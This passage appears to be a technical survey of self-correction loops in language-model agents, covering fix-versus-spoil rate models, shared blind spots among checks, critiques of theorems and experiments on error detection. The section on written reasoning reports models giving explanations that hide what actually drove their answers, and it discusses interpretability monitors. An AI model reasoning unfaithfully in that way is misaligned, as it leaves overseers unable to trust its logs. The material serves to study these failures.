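Take A = 0.90, e = 0.02 and c = 0.10. The review fixes 10 of the 100 wrong drafts but spoils 18 of the 900 right ones, so accuracy falls to 0.892. The agent is five times as likely to fix a wrong draft as to spoil a right one, but it has nine times as many right drafts to spoil. A review helps only if (1 − A)c is greater than Ae, which is the same as

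c/e > A/(1 − A)

The right-hand side rises steeply with accuracy. Reitich (2026) notes in *Correction and Corruption* that it is 3 when A is 0.75 and 19 when A is 0.95. At 95% accuracy, a review that makes more than one in 19 right answers wrong lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong answer. A review step that helps one model could therefore lower the accuracy of a more accurate one, even with the same c and e.

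The equation always holds for a batch of answers that someone has marked before and after the review, because it only tallies those marks. In one of Reitich's experiments, the model Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing worked solutions by another model, Mistral. It fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral fixed 263 answers and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%.

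Accuracy before and after self-correction isn't enough to determine how often a model fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Jie Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that one round of unaided self-correction lowered GPT-4's score on 200 school mathematics problems from 191 to 183. Reitich shows that GPT-4 could have spoiled 8 answers and fixed none, or spoiled 17 and fixed all 9 that were wrong. A developer would need to know which happened to be able to improve the loop, so Reitich recommends recording the outcome for each answer.

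### Many rounds

Now let the agent repeat the review, with the same c and e every time. Accuracy stops changing when the agent spoils as many answers as it fixes, which happens at

A* = c/(c + e)

For the refund agent this is 0.10/0.12, or about 0.833. Subtracting A* from both sides of the first equation gives

A′ − A* = (1 − c − e)(A − A*)

so each round leaves 88% of the remaining distance. Accuracy goes from 0.90 to 0.892, then 0.885, and after ten rounds it is about 0.852. If the agent had started at 0.70, it would have climbed towards the same 0.833.

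This is a contraction with a known rate, but only the average accuracy converges. Individual answers keep changing, and even at 0.833, each round would fix about 17 of the 1,000 decisions and introduce errors in about 17 others.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, arrived at the same model in different notation. Their confidence level CL is the share of right answers that the model keeps, or 1 − e, and their critique score CS is c. They write the accuracy after t rounds as

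Acc(t) = Upp − αᵗ · (Upp − Acc(0))

with Upp = CS/(1 − CL + CS) and α = CL − CS. Substituting 1 − e and c turns these into c/(c + e) and 1 − c − e. They call Upp an upper bound, which is right for a model that starts below it. For the refund agent, which starts above it, the same number is a floor.

They tested the formula on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight sets of questions. In each round they asked the question again and showed the model its previous answer. They estimated c and e from a single round, and the predicted curves closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. With Llama3-8B they also planted right and wrong first answers to set the starting accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100%, and accuracy always moved towards the same final value.

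If an external checker could recognise every right answer and stop the loop there, e would be zero and accuracy would tend to 100%. The refund agent would reach about 96.5% after ten rounds. Yang and colleagues simulated such a checker using the known answers, but a shop has no known answer to whether a complaint is justified.

*interwhen* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's reasoning while the model is still working. The checks are code, but a model has to extract the facts that the code examines, and it may extract them wrongly. The paper models the reasoning as steps that are right or wrong, and proves that checking always raises accuracy if the checker is complete, meaning that extraction errors never make a correct step look wrong. This holds even if the checker isn't sound, meaning that extraction errors can hide a violation. Such a checker isn't enough for safety, because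 the violations it misses still go through.

### When to stop

If c and e are known, the inequality becomes a rule for when to run another round. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, tested this rule on the mathematics problem sets GSM8K and MATH, and on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions. They treat the language model as both the controller and the system being controlled.

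Repeated self-correction raised the accuracy of o3-mini by 3.4 percentage points and that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6, and left o4-mini unchanged. GPT-5 and four other models became less accurate. (Liu and Meng report a total of seven models, but these add up to eight.) The models that didn't get worse were those that changed fewer than 0.5% of their correct answers to incorrect ones.

The theory doesn't single out 0.5%. Rearranging the inequality gives a limit of

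e < c(1 − A)/A

With c = 0.10, the break-even rate for spoiling correct answers is 1.1% for a model that is right 90% of the time and about 0.5% for one that is right 95% of the time. A model that fixes more of its errors can spoil more correct answers and still break even. The 0.5% boundary therefore applies to these models on these questions, and a team using other models or questions would need to calculate its own.

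Liu and Meng also tried to lower e directly, with a prompt that makes the model verify its answer before revising it. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between models, because only the prompt changes. GPT-4o-mini's error introduction rate fell from 2% to 0%, and a loss of 6.2 percentage points became a gain of 0.2. A 2% rate can lower accuracy by at most 2 points per round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The prompt hardly affected models that were already below the boundary, as the theory predicts.

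A gain of 0.2 points is still very small. A model that never changes its answer also has e = 0, but its c is 0 as well, so the review wastes money. Liu and Meng conclude that prompts can stop self-correction from doing harm, but real gains need a higher c, which probably requires training.

### Whether the rates stay constant

The formula for a single batch requires no assumptions, but the prediction for many rounds assumes that the rates c and e stay constant. An earlier version of Liu and Meng's paper, *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* (2026), defines both rates separately for each round, which allows them to change. Yang and colleagues argue that the rates can't depend on the round because the model sees only its latest answer. They found nearly constant rates over several rounds with Llama3-8B.

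The argument is incomplete because the next answer may depend on everything in the latest answer, not just on whether it was right. In the cracked kettle example, refunds of $90 and $80 are both wrong, but the budget code rejects only the $90 refund, so a draft of $80 can remain uncorrected for many more rounds.

Questions also differ in difficulty, and this alone makes c fall. Suppose that 50 of the 100 wrong drafts each have a 20% chance of being fixed in each round, the other 50 can't be fixed, and the agent never spoils a right draft. On average, the first round fixes 10 of the 100, giving a measured c of 0.10. The second fixes 8 of the remaining 90, or 8.9%, and the third fixes 6.4 of the remaining 82, or 7.8%. Someone who measured c only in the first round would expect accuracy to approach 100%, but it can't exceed 95%.

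Programming tests show this pattern strongly. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* followed GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they repaired their own programs. A failing program was 36 times as likely to recover if another of the model's first attempts at the same task had passed. The first repair attempt produced 53% of the total improvement, but many programs never recovered, and in 38% to 49% of those cases the model produced the same wrong program ten times in a row. If c were constant, the 53% figure would require a recovery chance of about one half per attempt, and hardly any program would still fail after ten. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length kept improving with repeated feedback, while others soon levelled off. It also found that mistakes in a program's logic were harder to fix than crashes or syntax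 errors.

The error introduction rate can also change. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, answers leave the loop when a model judges them correct, and the models became worse at recognising the correct answers that remained. Selection could explain this, since the correct answers that are easy to recognise leave first.

Reitich tested most directly whether measured rates carry over to new cases, using arithmetic problems at five levels of difficulty. Rates measured on one sample predicted accuracy on a new sample with the same mix to within 0.8 percentage points on average. When Reitich reweighted the sample so that all problems had the same difficulty, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced the error to 3.8 points. A shop that measured its rates in a month of simple complaints about cracked kettles should therefore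 not rely on them after Christmas, when more complaints are about late deliveries and gifts.

The rates also depend on details of the prompt. In another experiment, a model chose among four answers to each of 200 problems, with the original answer listed first. Shuffling the list raised c from about 0.26 to 0.35 but also raised e from 0.017 to 0.084. The model had often kept the original answer largely because of its position. In a programming test, a model revised 357 programs that already worked. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and the program, and 100 when it also saw material written by another model.

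The probability model also assumes that a right answer is equally likely to survive a review however it was produced, which is a problem when different reviews are chained. Reitich measured one step in which an AI model revised its answer after seeing another's solution, and a second in which a third model checked the result. Reitich then multiplied the rates for the two steps to predict the final accuracy on new problems. The prediction was off by about 12 percentage points for pairs of linear equations and 11 for the hardest arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced these errors to about 2 and 6 points.

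The two-state model is therefore a good way to audit a loop and a reasonable way to forecast a few rounds on similar cases, but it doesn't provide a guarantee. Even if the rates were constant, it would describe only the average accuracy, and an agent with an accuracy of 0.833 pays the wrong refund in one case out of six.

### Checks with a shared blind spot

Developers often hope to reach a low error rate by adding more checks. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of bad drafts. If their misses are independent, a bad draft gets past all of them with probability

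0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8%. Now suppose that 5% of bad drafts are of a kind that none of the checks can recognise, and that each check independently misses 20% of the rest. The combined miss rate is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0576

or about 5.8%, which is seven times as high. (Each check alone then misses 24%. If each misses 20% including the blind spot, the combined rate is 5.4%.) However many checks of this kind the shop adds, the rate never falls below 5%.

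For the refund agent, the blind spot might be a discount that appears only on the invoice. If all three checks read the order page but not the invoice, they will all approve a refund of the full price. A fourth check with the same blind spot lowers the miss rate from 5.8% to 5.2%, while one that reads the invoice and misses 20% of bad drafts of every kind lowers it to 1.2%.

Shared blind spots seem to be common among language models. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies make correlated errors, that models used as judges prefer their own output, and that a single token can fool some of these judges. Using another company's model for the second check therefore helps less than one might expect. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents a theory of how failures spread through teams of agents and acknowledges that shared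 training data or inputs violate the theory's independence assumption.

One apparent counterexample is weak. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), two agents built on different models looked up hazard codes for seven chemical substances. If their failures were independent, both agents would be expected to fail in about three runs, but this never happened. However, the failures clustered by substance, with one agent failing on only one substance and the other on three. Even if those substances were random, the chance of no overlap would be 4 in 7.

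The shop can avoid assuming independence by testing the three checks together on drafts it knows are bad. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.8% get past all three, it would need to test about 375 such drafts and catch every one. The drafts would also have to resemble future mistakes, including kinds that nobody at the shop has thought of.

When one model reviews its own work repeatedly, the blind spot could be much larger than 5%, because every round uses the same training and usually the same information. The programs that came back unchanged ten times also suggest a larger blind spot. Measuring how well models detect their own errors requires experiments, but one recent paper claims to derive it mathematically.

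### A spectral theory of missed errors

Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* planted errors in text and found that language models often corrected an error in a user's message but not the same error in their own output. The average rate of this blind spot was 64.5% across 14 models without special training in reasoning. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced blind spots by 89.3%.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer an explanation that they call SPARC. It follows a small disturbance in the model's internal vectors from one token to the next. A matrix J(t) describes how a small change at one step alters the next, and the product over all steps is

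F = J(T) · … · J(2) · J(1)

The spectral radius ρ of F is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If ρ is below 1, applying F repeatedly shrinks every disturbance toward zero. The main theorem is that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1.

The proof doesn't establish this, because it assumes that a model can detect shrinking errors but not growing ones, and nothing in the definitions connects growth with detection. A growing error could just as plausibly be easier to detect. The proof also treats other people's errors as text and the model's own errors as disturbances in its vectors, although a model receives its own earlier words as text too.

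One of the supporting lemmas is false. It states that the spectral radius of a product of matrices never exceeds the product of their spectral radii. The two repair procedures in the earlier switching example are a counterexample. Each has a spectral radius of zero, because using it twice removes every error, but alternating between them quadruples the remaining error every two steps.

Another theorem states that a word like "Wait" triggers self-correction exactly when its effect on the vectors, κ, is above

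(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The calculation in the proof shows that κ must be below this value, but the theorem reverses the inequality. The formula also fails when ρ is 1 or more, the range where the blind spot is supposed to exist, because the threshold is then zero or negative and any word would pass it. To reproduce the effect of "Wait", Petrova and Vejsiu use ρ = 0.95, where there is no blind spot to remove according to their main theorem.

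The paper also contains a theorem about training, in which the condition for stable learning is that the size of a certain matrix C is below 1. A zero matrix has size zero, so it meets this condition. But according to the proof, ordinary training on correct examples fails the condition because it makes C zero, which leaves its size undefined.

Petrova and Vejsiu report that ρ was above 1 in models with blind-spot rates around 60% and below 1 in models with rates around 10%. If other researchers confirm this, ρ could be a useful diagnostic even without a theory. But the two groups of models were also trained differently, so the comparison can't show that ρ is the cause of the difference. The reported 3.2% error is for a straight line fitted to the data, but the theorem predicts only a yes-or-no outcome.

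### A regret theorem checked by Lean

A proof checker would have rejected the false lemma and the reversed inequality. It would also have required an explicit definition or assumption relating growth to noticing. The regret theorem that Li and colleagues released in October 2026 has been checked this way, with all thirteen of its numbered results formalized in Lean.

The theorem covers agents that write reusable instructions for themselves, such as "for a damaged item, refund the price of that item only". Such an agent can incur losses while it lacks a good instruction, when it chooses the wrong one, or when it doesn't carry one out as intended. Li and colleagues bound each of these losses and add them up.

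The part about writing instructions is closest to the two-state model. Suppose each attempt has a chance of at least r of producing a usable instruction, however many attempts have already failed. The chance that k attempts all fail is then at most (1 − r)ᵏ. If the agent spends τ tasks on the attempts and then faces n more tasks, and even a usable instruction costs up to δ per task compared with the ideal, the expected loss from this source is at most

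τ + n · (δ + (1 − r)ᵏ)

For r = 0.2, n = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and one task of delay per attempt, the bound is about 127 with ten attempts and about 41 with thirty. The average regret per task tends to zero if the number of attempts keeps growing, δ shrinks to zero, and the other losses grow more slowly than the number of tasks.

Lean can't check whether these assumptions hold for a real agent. Li and colleagues leave that to whoever uses the theorem: "Applications must establish their contracts."

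The assumption about r is demanding because it must hold after every series of failures. The coding models that returned the same wrong program ten times, for example, may have had almost no chance of success at the eleventh attempt. If r is zero for some type of complaint, more attempts don't help and the bound is useless for that type. Measuring the average success rate isn't enough to verify the assumption, because the average can be high even if success is very unlikely in some cases.

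The theorem also assumes that the feedback the agent accepts is a representative sample of how its decisions turned out, unless a correction for the bias has been proven. Shops get biased feedback because customers who receive too little write back, while those who receive too much usually don't. An agent that learned from those messages could become steadily more generous while its measured loss went down.

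Further assumptions limit how far the real agent's behaviour may differ from the mathematical reference process. The model must include the agent's complete state, including its memory, library of instructions and remaining resources. Lean also can't verify whether the formal loss measures what the shop cares about. Machine-checked proofs of deployed architectures have the same gap between the proof and the running system.

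The assumptions don't contradict each other, at least. Li and colleagues construct a simple agent that satisfies them all, for k² + k tasks, and compare it with two alternatives: repairing its procedure at once and never reflecting. Its regret is at most

(2 + ln 2) · k + k² · 2⁻ᵏ + 1/4

For k = 100, this allows about 270 units of loss beyond the better alternative over 10,100 tasks, where one unit is the largest possible loss on a task. As in the earlier square-root example, the total allowed loss grows with the number of tasks while the average per task shrinks.

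Low average regret can also hide a disaster, because the theorem caps the loss on each task at 1. Suppose the reserve account holds $50,000 and the shop scores losses as fractions of that amount. Overpaying by $45 then counts as 0.0009, and emptying the account counts as 1. Emptying the account once in 10,100 tasks raises the agent's average loss by only about 0.0001. An agent could do this more than once and still satisfy the theorem's bound.

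Better learning cannot remove the problem entirely either. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret for a simplified setting in which the agent seldom finds out how its choices turned out. For any learning method, there are circumstances in which regret grows at least in proportion to the square root of T/q, within a certain range, where T is the number of tasks and q is the chance of seeing an outcome.

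The theorem's limit on resource use does hold in every run. The agent never exceeds a fixed budget, even counting failed attempts. This follows from capping the number of attempts and the resources each can use, much as the budget code caps payments, and it would hold even if the agent learned nothing.

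## Experiments on detecting and correcting reasoning errors

A cap on attempts limits how much compute a loop uses, but it doesn't improve the answers. To improve them, the model has to detect that a draft is wrong and then use that information to write a better one. Experimenters can test the second ability separately by giving the model perfect information about its mistakes. Models often fail to detect their errors, and many also fail to correct them.

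### Revision without outside help

Early results were discouraging. In 2023 and 2024, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning when reviewing it without outside information, and sometimes made it worse. Gladys Tyen and colleagues found that models could correct a mistake when given its location, but were poor at finding it themselves. Ryo Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024 and concluded that impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons had made self-correction look better than it was.

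Newer models are much better at correcting themselves on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and then revise their answers without feedback. The gains were largest on Boolean satisfiability puzzles, in which the model must set each variable to true or false to make a formula true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check by substitution. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6% and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%. Each model changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the puzzles.

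When Claude Haiku 4.5 revised its answers to multiple-choice questions from a difficult reasoning test, it changed 12.75% of them from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Only 35% of its first answers were right, so it abandoned more than a third of its right answers. In the word-association game Codenames, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse than without revision.

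Stav and colleagues think revision helps most where the model can check an answer against explicit criteria. They asked two other models to rate how easily answers in each part of the reasoning test could be checked, and these ratings correlated with the gains (0.65, where 1 is a perfect correlation). If they are right, the refund agent should be better at rechecking its arithmetic than at reconsidering whether a complaint is justified. The experiment didn't test other ways of using the same computation, such as taking a vote among several fresh answers, so some of the gain may not come from checking.

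Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models. Revising an answer once lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, for 10 of 28 on school mathematics and for 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Revision raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in mathematics from 17.4% to 43.0%, correcting 381 wrong answers but also making 44 of its 230 right answers wrong.

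OLMo-3 7B answered 533 of 1,319 questions correctly both before and after reviewing its answers. It could keep or change each answer, and it kept all 1,301 that the software could read, including 768 wrong ones. In 432 cases it gave no explicit verdict, so the software kept the answer by default. This loop would seem to work perfectly if judged only by whether the answers had stopped changing.

Zhang compared five revision prompts on the reading questions. All five lowered the average accuracy of 11 models, and prompts that pushed harder for a change lowered it more.

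A developer might therefore want to revise only the answers that need it. Zhang trained gates that use the first answer and signs such as the model's confidence to decide whether to run a revision. For Qwen2.5 7B on the reading questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder 30B on the cause-and-effect questions, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate left it at 56.1%. Even when Zhang chose the best policy for each model and task in advance, accuracy fell below that of the first answers in 10 of 82 cases. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory, because the surviving records don't establish that every gate was tested on new questions.

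### The blind spot

When a model leaves an error uncorrected, it may lack the knowledge to correct it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* separates these cases by planting the same error in the user's message and in the model's own answer. The blind spot is

1 − P(own)/P(user)

where P(own) and P(user) are the shares of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%, close to Tsui's average of 64.5%.

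Tsui attributes the gap to training data, because people who write example answers seldom include a mistake and then correct it. In the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, the median answer contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while the median transcripts in two large collections of reasoning transcripts contained 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on only 5,306 such transcripts reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though almost none of them were about mathematics and most of the test was. Models trained to reason at length had a small blind spot or none, so the 64.5% figure doesn't apply to the reasoning models that many agents now use.

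Tsui also found a direction in the model's internal vectors that distinguishes the user's text from the model's own. Moving the vectors towards the "user" end made two small models correct more of the errors in their own answers, which is good evidence that they already had the knowledge to do so. Adding "Wait" also helped but barely moved the vectors in this direction, so it seems to work in another way.

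Tsui measured the blind spot with planted errors, so the result isn't the share of its own mistakes that a model misses. In a further test, Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message, where they appeared as someone else's work. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. The models may not know enough to correct the rest.

All the drafts in the three main test sets contain errors, so the large benefit from "Wait" doesn't show how often the word would make a model abandon a right answer. Models often abandoned right answers in Zhang's experiments.

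### Finding the wrong step

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* measured how well three older models recognized and repaired their own errors on 500 of the harder problems in a school mathematics test. It also asked each model to locate its error, then gave the model that location as a hint.

| Model | Errors made | Recognised as wrong | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
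| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired almost three times as many errors as it recognised. This is possible because a model can solve a problem again and get it right without noticing the original mistake. GPT-3.5's high recognition rate may be less impressive than it looks, because the models judged only wrong solutions, and a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

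The study's main proposal, the error depth hypothesis, is that stronger models make fewer arithmetic errors, so a larger share of their remaining errors are misunderstandings of the problem, which are harder to repair. This is plausible. A refund agent that miscalculates 2 × 45 can redo the multiplication, but if it wrongly believes that both $45 kettles arrived cracked, redoing the multiplication will still give $90.

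The evidence for the hypothesis is thin, though. DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest model, repaired 5 of its 30 errors, so its true repair rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates. The models also classified their own errors, which they may not have understood. According to the paper's abstract, hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat repaired 8 errors with a hint and 5 without.

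Errors may be easier to locate when the reasoning has clearly separated steps. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (December 2026 version) describes Thought-ICS, a method in which the model writes one complete thought at a time. After a wrong answer, the model identifies the first faulty thought. The software deletes that thought and everything after it, and the model continues from there.

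In one experiment, software used the known answers to tell each of eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, whether it was wrong. The model then had to find the faulty thought. Depending on the model, the part of the reasoning it kept was free of errors in 36% to 90% of cases, compared with 17% to 67% for ordinary running text. Three Claude models judged where the first error in each solution was, and all three agreed on 68% of the solutions.

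Models were 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer from an error-free beginning as from one that still contained the mistake. Part of this difference may be because errors are easier to locate in easier problems. Still, the method gave larger gains than the same procedure with running text, which had the same help from the known answers.

Without the known answers, the models had to judge their own work. They flagged 75.7% of the wrong answers, but also about a quarter of the right ones. The loop corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong. At these rates, by the break-even rule of the two-state model, the loop raises accuracy only if initial accuracy is below about 73%. If initial accuracy were 90%, the loop would correct about one answer in 100 and make between three and four wrong.

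### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

All these methods look for errors in the text a model writes. If that text doesn't reflect the computation that produced the answer, a reviewer can correct every line and still miss the cause of the mistake.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured one option, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The refund agent could similarly approve a claim because the customer threatened to write a bad review but give the cracked lid as its reason, and a person reading the log would find nothing wrong.

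In the same year, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints in the prompts. They asked models whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. Some models gave the same answer to both questions, with a plausible argument each time. The estimated rate of this rationalisation was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, so the problem varies greatly between models and tests.

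A model's later explanation of an error isn't reliable either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared frontier models' explanations with the same models' accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and found that the explanations didn't always match. This matters for agents like Reflexion, which store their explanations as lessons for later tasks.

Some researchers therefore look for signs of trouble outside the text. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, used the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. At each step t they calculated

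I(t) = D(t) + H(t)

where H(t) is the entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely, and D(t) measures how much the probabilities changed since the previous step. They took the highest value of I in a solution as its instability. Given one wrong and one right solution to school mathematics problems, this score was higher for the wrong one 66% to 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An early peak was more often followed by a right answer than a late one, perhaps because the model still had room to recover.

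That is useful for choosing which answers a person should review, but too weak to be the only basis for approving a payment. D(t) can also be large in sound text. After "refund", the model may give a dollar sign high probability, and after the dollar sign, a number, so the probabilities change completely although nothing has gone wrong. Chen and colleagues tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters and present the method as a diagnostic, not a way to correct answers.

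Other monitors read the network's internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, though Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

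Monitoring a model's internal activity can take little extra compute. In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) detected looping and drifting agents this way without any additional calls to the model, although they had only 35 labelled examples. But such a monitor can still misinterpret the activity it reads, and a safety guarantee would require a bound on how often that happens.

### Correction with exact feedback

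In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a perfect error detector by using rules that a short program can check completely. One group of tasks required a text to have an exact number of words and include certain words or phrases. Another mostly required particular words at particular places, such as the end of a sentence. The third fixed the number of sentences and either banned some words or limited the length of each sentence.

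After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, including how many words to add or delete. The model could revise up to eight times. A run succeeded as soon as one draft y satisfied all the rules together:

J(y) = c₁(y) × c₂(y) × … × cₙ(y) = 1

where each c is 1 if the draft obeys that rule and 0 if it doesn't. Nineteen models attempted 480 tasks in each group, or 27,360 runs in total. Success averaged over the three groups ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%, as this selection of models shows.

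| Model | Exact-length tasks: first draft | Exact-length tasks: after eight revisions | Average over all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 96.2% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 30.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% | 17.4% |

Revising with feedback works extremely well for the best models. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never hit the exact length on the first attempt, but almost always did within eight revisions. Qwen3 32B usually failed, even though its feedback was equally accurate. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on average than Llama 3.1 70B.

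The gap between stronger and weaker revisers comes mostly from how the models revise rather than from the quality of their first drafts. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 240 exact-length tasks by giving different models the same first draft. Starting from drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 85.4% of the time and GLM-4 itself 8.3%. In six such comparisons, Llama's success rate was higher by 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points. Llama also did better with the other models' drafts than with its own.

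### How models respond to a correction

To examine this more closely, Jiang and colleagues borrowed a method from control engineering, in which one applies known inputs to a system and records its response. Let d(t) be the number of words by which a draft exceeds its target, and a(t) the change the model makes. The next error is

d(t+1) = d(t) + a(t)

so an exact correction has a(t) = −d(t). They kept each text fixed, varied only the target length and plotted the typical change against the requested one.

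Each of the ten models had its own curve, which stayed similar on new texts. Gemma 2 9B came fairly close to the requested changes. Qwen3 32B could delete too much and add too little. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged for any request between deleting 10 words and adding 20. If a draft were eight words too long and this model were told to delete eight words, the draft would therefore usually stay the same length.

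A stability proof for a text loop would need a description of how the model responds, and these curves are the closest thing anyone has measured. Jiang and colleagues also tested how well the curves predict edits in ordinary runs with several revisions. Using each model's own curve instead of one curve for all models reduced the average prediction error by 1.91 words, or 11%, which implies a remaining error of about 15 words per edit. The curves help predict edits, but they don't provide what a proof needs, which is a limit that holds for every edit.

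Between 79% and 90% of the failed runs, depending on the group of tasks, repeated an earlier draft exactly. About half to 70% ended with three identical drafts in a row. In control terms, these loops had reached a fixed point that violated the rules, and the model returned to it even after reading a complete list of the violations.

When Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed runs up to round 32, only 12 succeeded, 10 of them with Llama 3.1 8B. Among runs that were still unsuccessful after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to succeed later, even after adjusting for how far they were from the target.

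The old drafts in the conversation seem to make the repetition more likely. In 203 stuck runs by two models, Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier drafts and feedback but kept the current draft and its list of violations. Llama 3.1 8B then wrote something new 42 percentage points more often, and GLM-4 9B 49 points more often. Their final success rates rose by much less, to 21.7% and 8.3%. With other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes increased repetition.

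### What near-perfect success proves

GPT-5.6 Sol failed in about three of its 1,440 runs, and in none of the 480 tasks in the third group. This refutes any general claim that language models can't act reliably on precise feedback. But at 95% confidence, the third group's results are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.6%, and that estimate applies only to tasks like those tested.

The success rates in this experiment measure whether the agent finishes its work, not whether it is safe. The program is a sound checker for its rules, so a failed run ends without an approved draft. With this checker, Qwen3 1.7B is as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol, though far less useful.

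The rules also cover only the form of the text. A model could meet a word count by deleting an important condition from a refund policy, as long as the required phrases remained. Jiang and colleagues note that they didn't measure whether revisions preserved the text's meaning or quality. The budget code has the same limitation, since it accepts an $80 refund for a $45 kettle.

Agents rarely get feedback from a program that lists every flaw in their reasoning, because such a program would nearly have to solve the problem itself. The main exceptions are code that must pass tests and proofs that must satisfy a proof checker.

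### Two complete correction loops

Developers' loops have to detect and correct errors with imperfect tools. CyberCorrect, the system by Wu and colleagues, uses different instructions for different types of error. It corrected the 35% discount by prompting for the multiplication. If there is a gap in the logic, it prompts for the missing step, and if a premise is doubtful, it prompts for a second check of the facts. If the error score rises by more than 0.1 after a revision, the software restores the previous version.

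CyberCorrect raised accuracy on 440 reasoning problems from 58.4% without correction to 79.8%. The best competing method, which has the model answer verification questions about its draft, reached 73.6%. Removing CyberCorrect's error detector lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, and removing its tailored instructions lowered it by 5.6. CyberCorrect repaired 78.3% of the arithmetic errors but only 54.2% of the false premises, which fits the idea that misunderstandings are harder to repair than slips.

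Wu and colleagues also report that the system corrected 68.7% of the answers that were wrong at first. If it started from the same 58.4% accuracy, these corrections alone would have raised accuracy to about 87%. Final accuracy was 79.8%, so the system would also have made about 12% of the initially right answers wrong. At these rates, an agent that was already right in 90% of cases would become less accurate.

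CyberCorrect used more computation than the majority vote it was compared with. It averaged 14.7 model calls per problem, while the vote used five calls to generate five answers and reached 67.5%. Wu and colleagues didn't test a vote with 15 answers, which would have used about as many calls as CyberCorrect. A lighter version of CyberCorrect with about half the calls still reached 77.9%, so extra computation probably doesn't fully explain its advantage. On two public tests, the full system scored 7.8 and 8.8 points higher than no correction, but Wu and colleagues reported no comparison with voting on those tests.

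Reflection-Driven Control, by Wang and colleagues, is for agents that write code. When the model labels code "UNSAFE", the software retrieves similar past repairs and, if it finds too few good matches, general security guidelines. The model uses these to write a new version. If that version passes a compilation check, the software saves it in memory for later use. Unlike CyberCorrect, this loop gets some information from outside the model, though compilation shows only that the code can run.

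Wang and colleagues evaluated the results with CodeQL, a program that searches code for known types of vulnerability.

| Model | Secure code: without and with reflection | Reported pass rate: without and with reflection |
|---|---|---|
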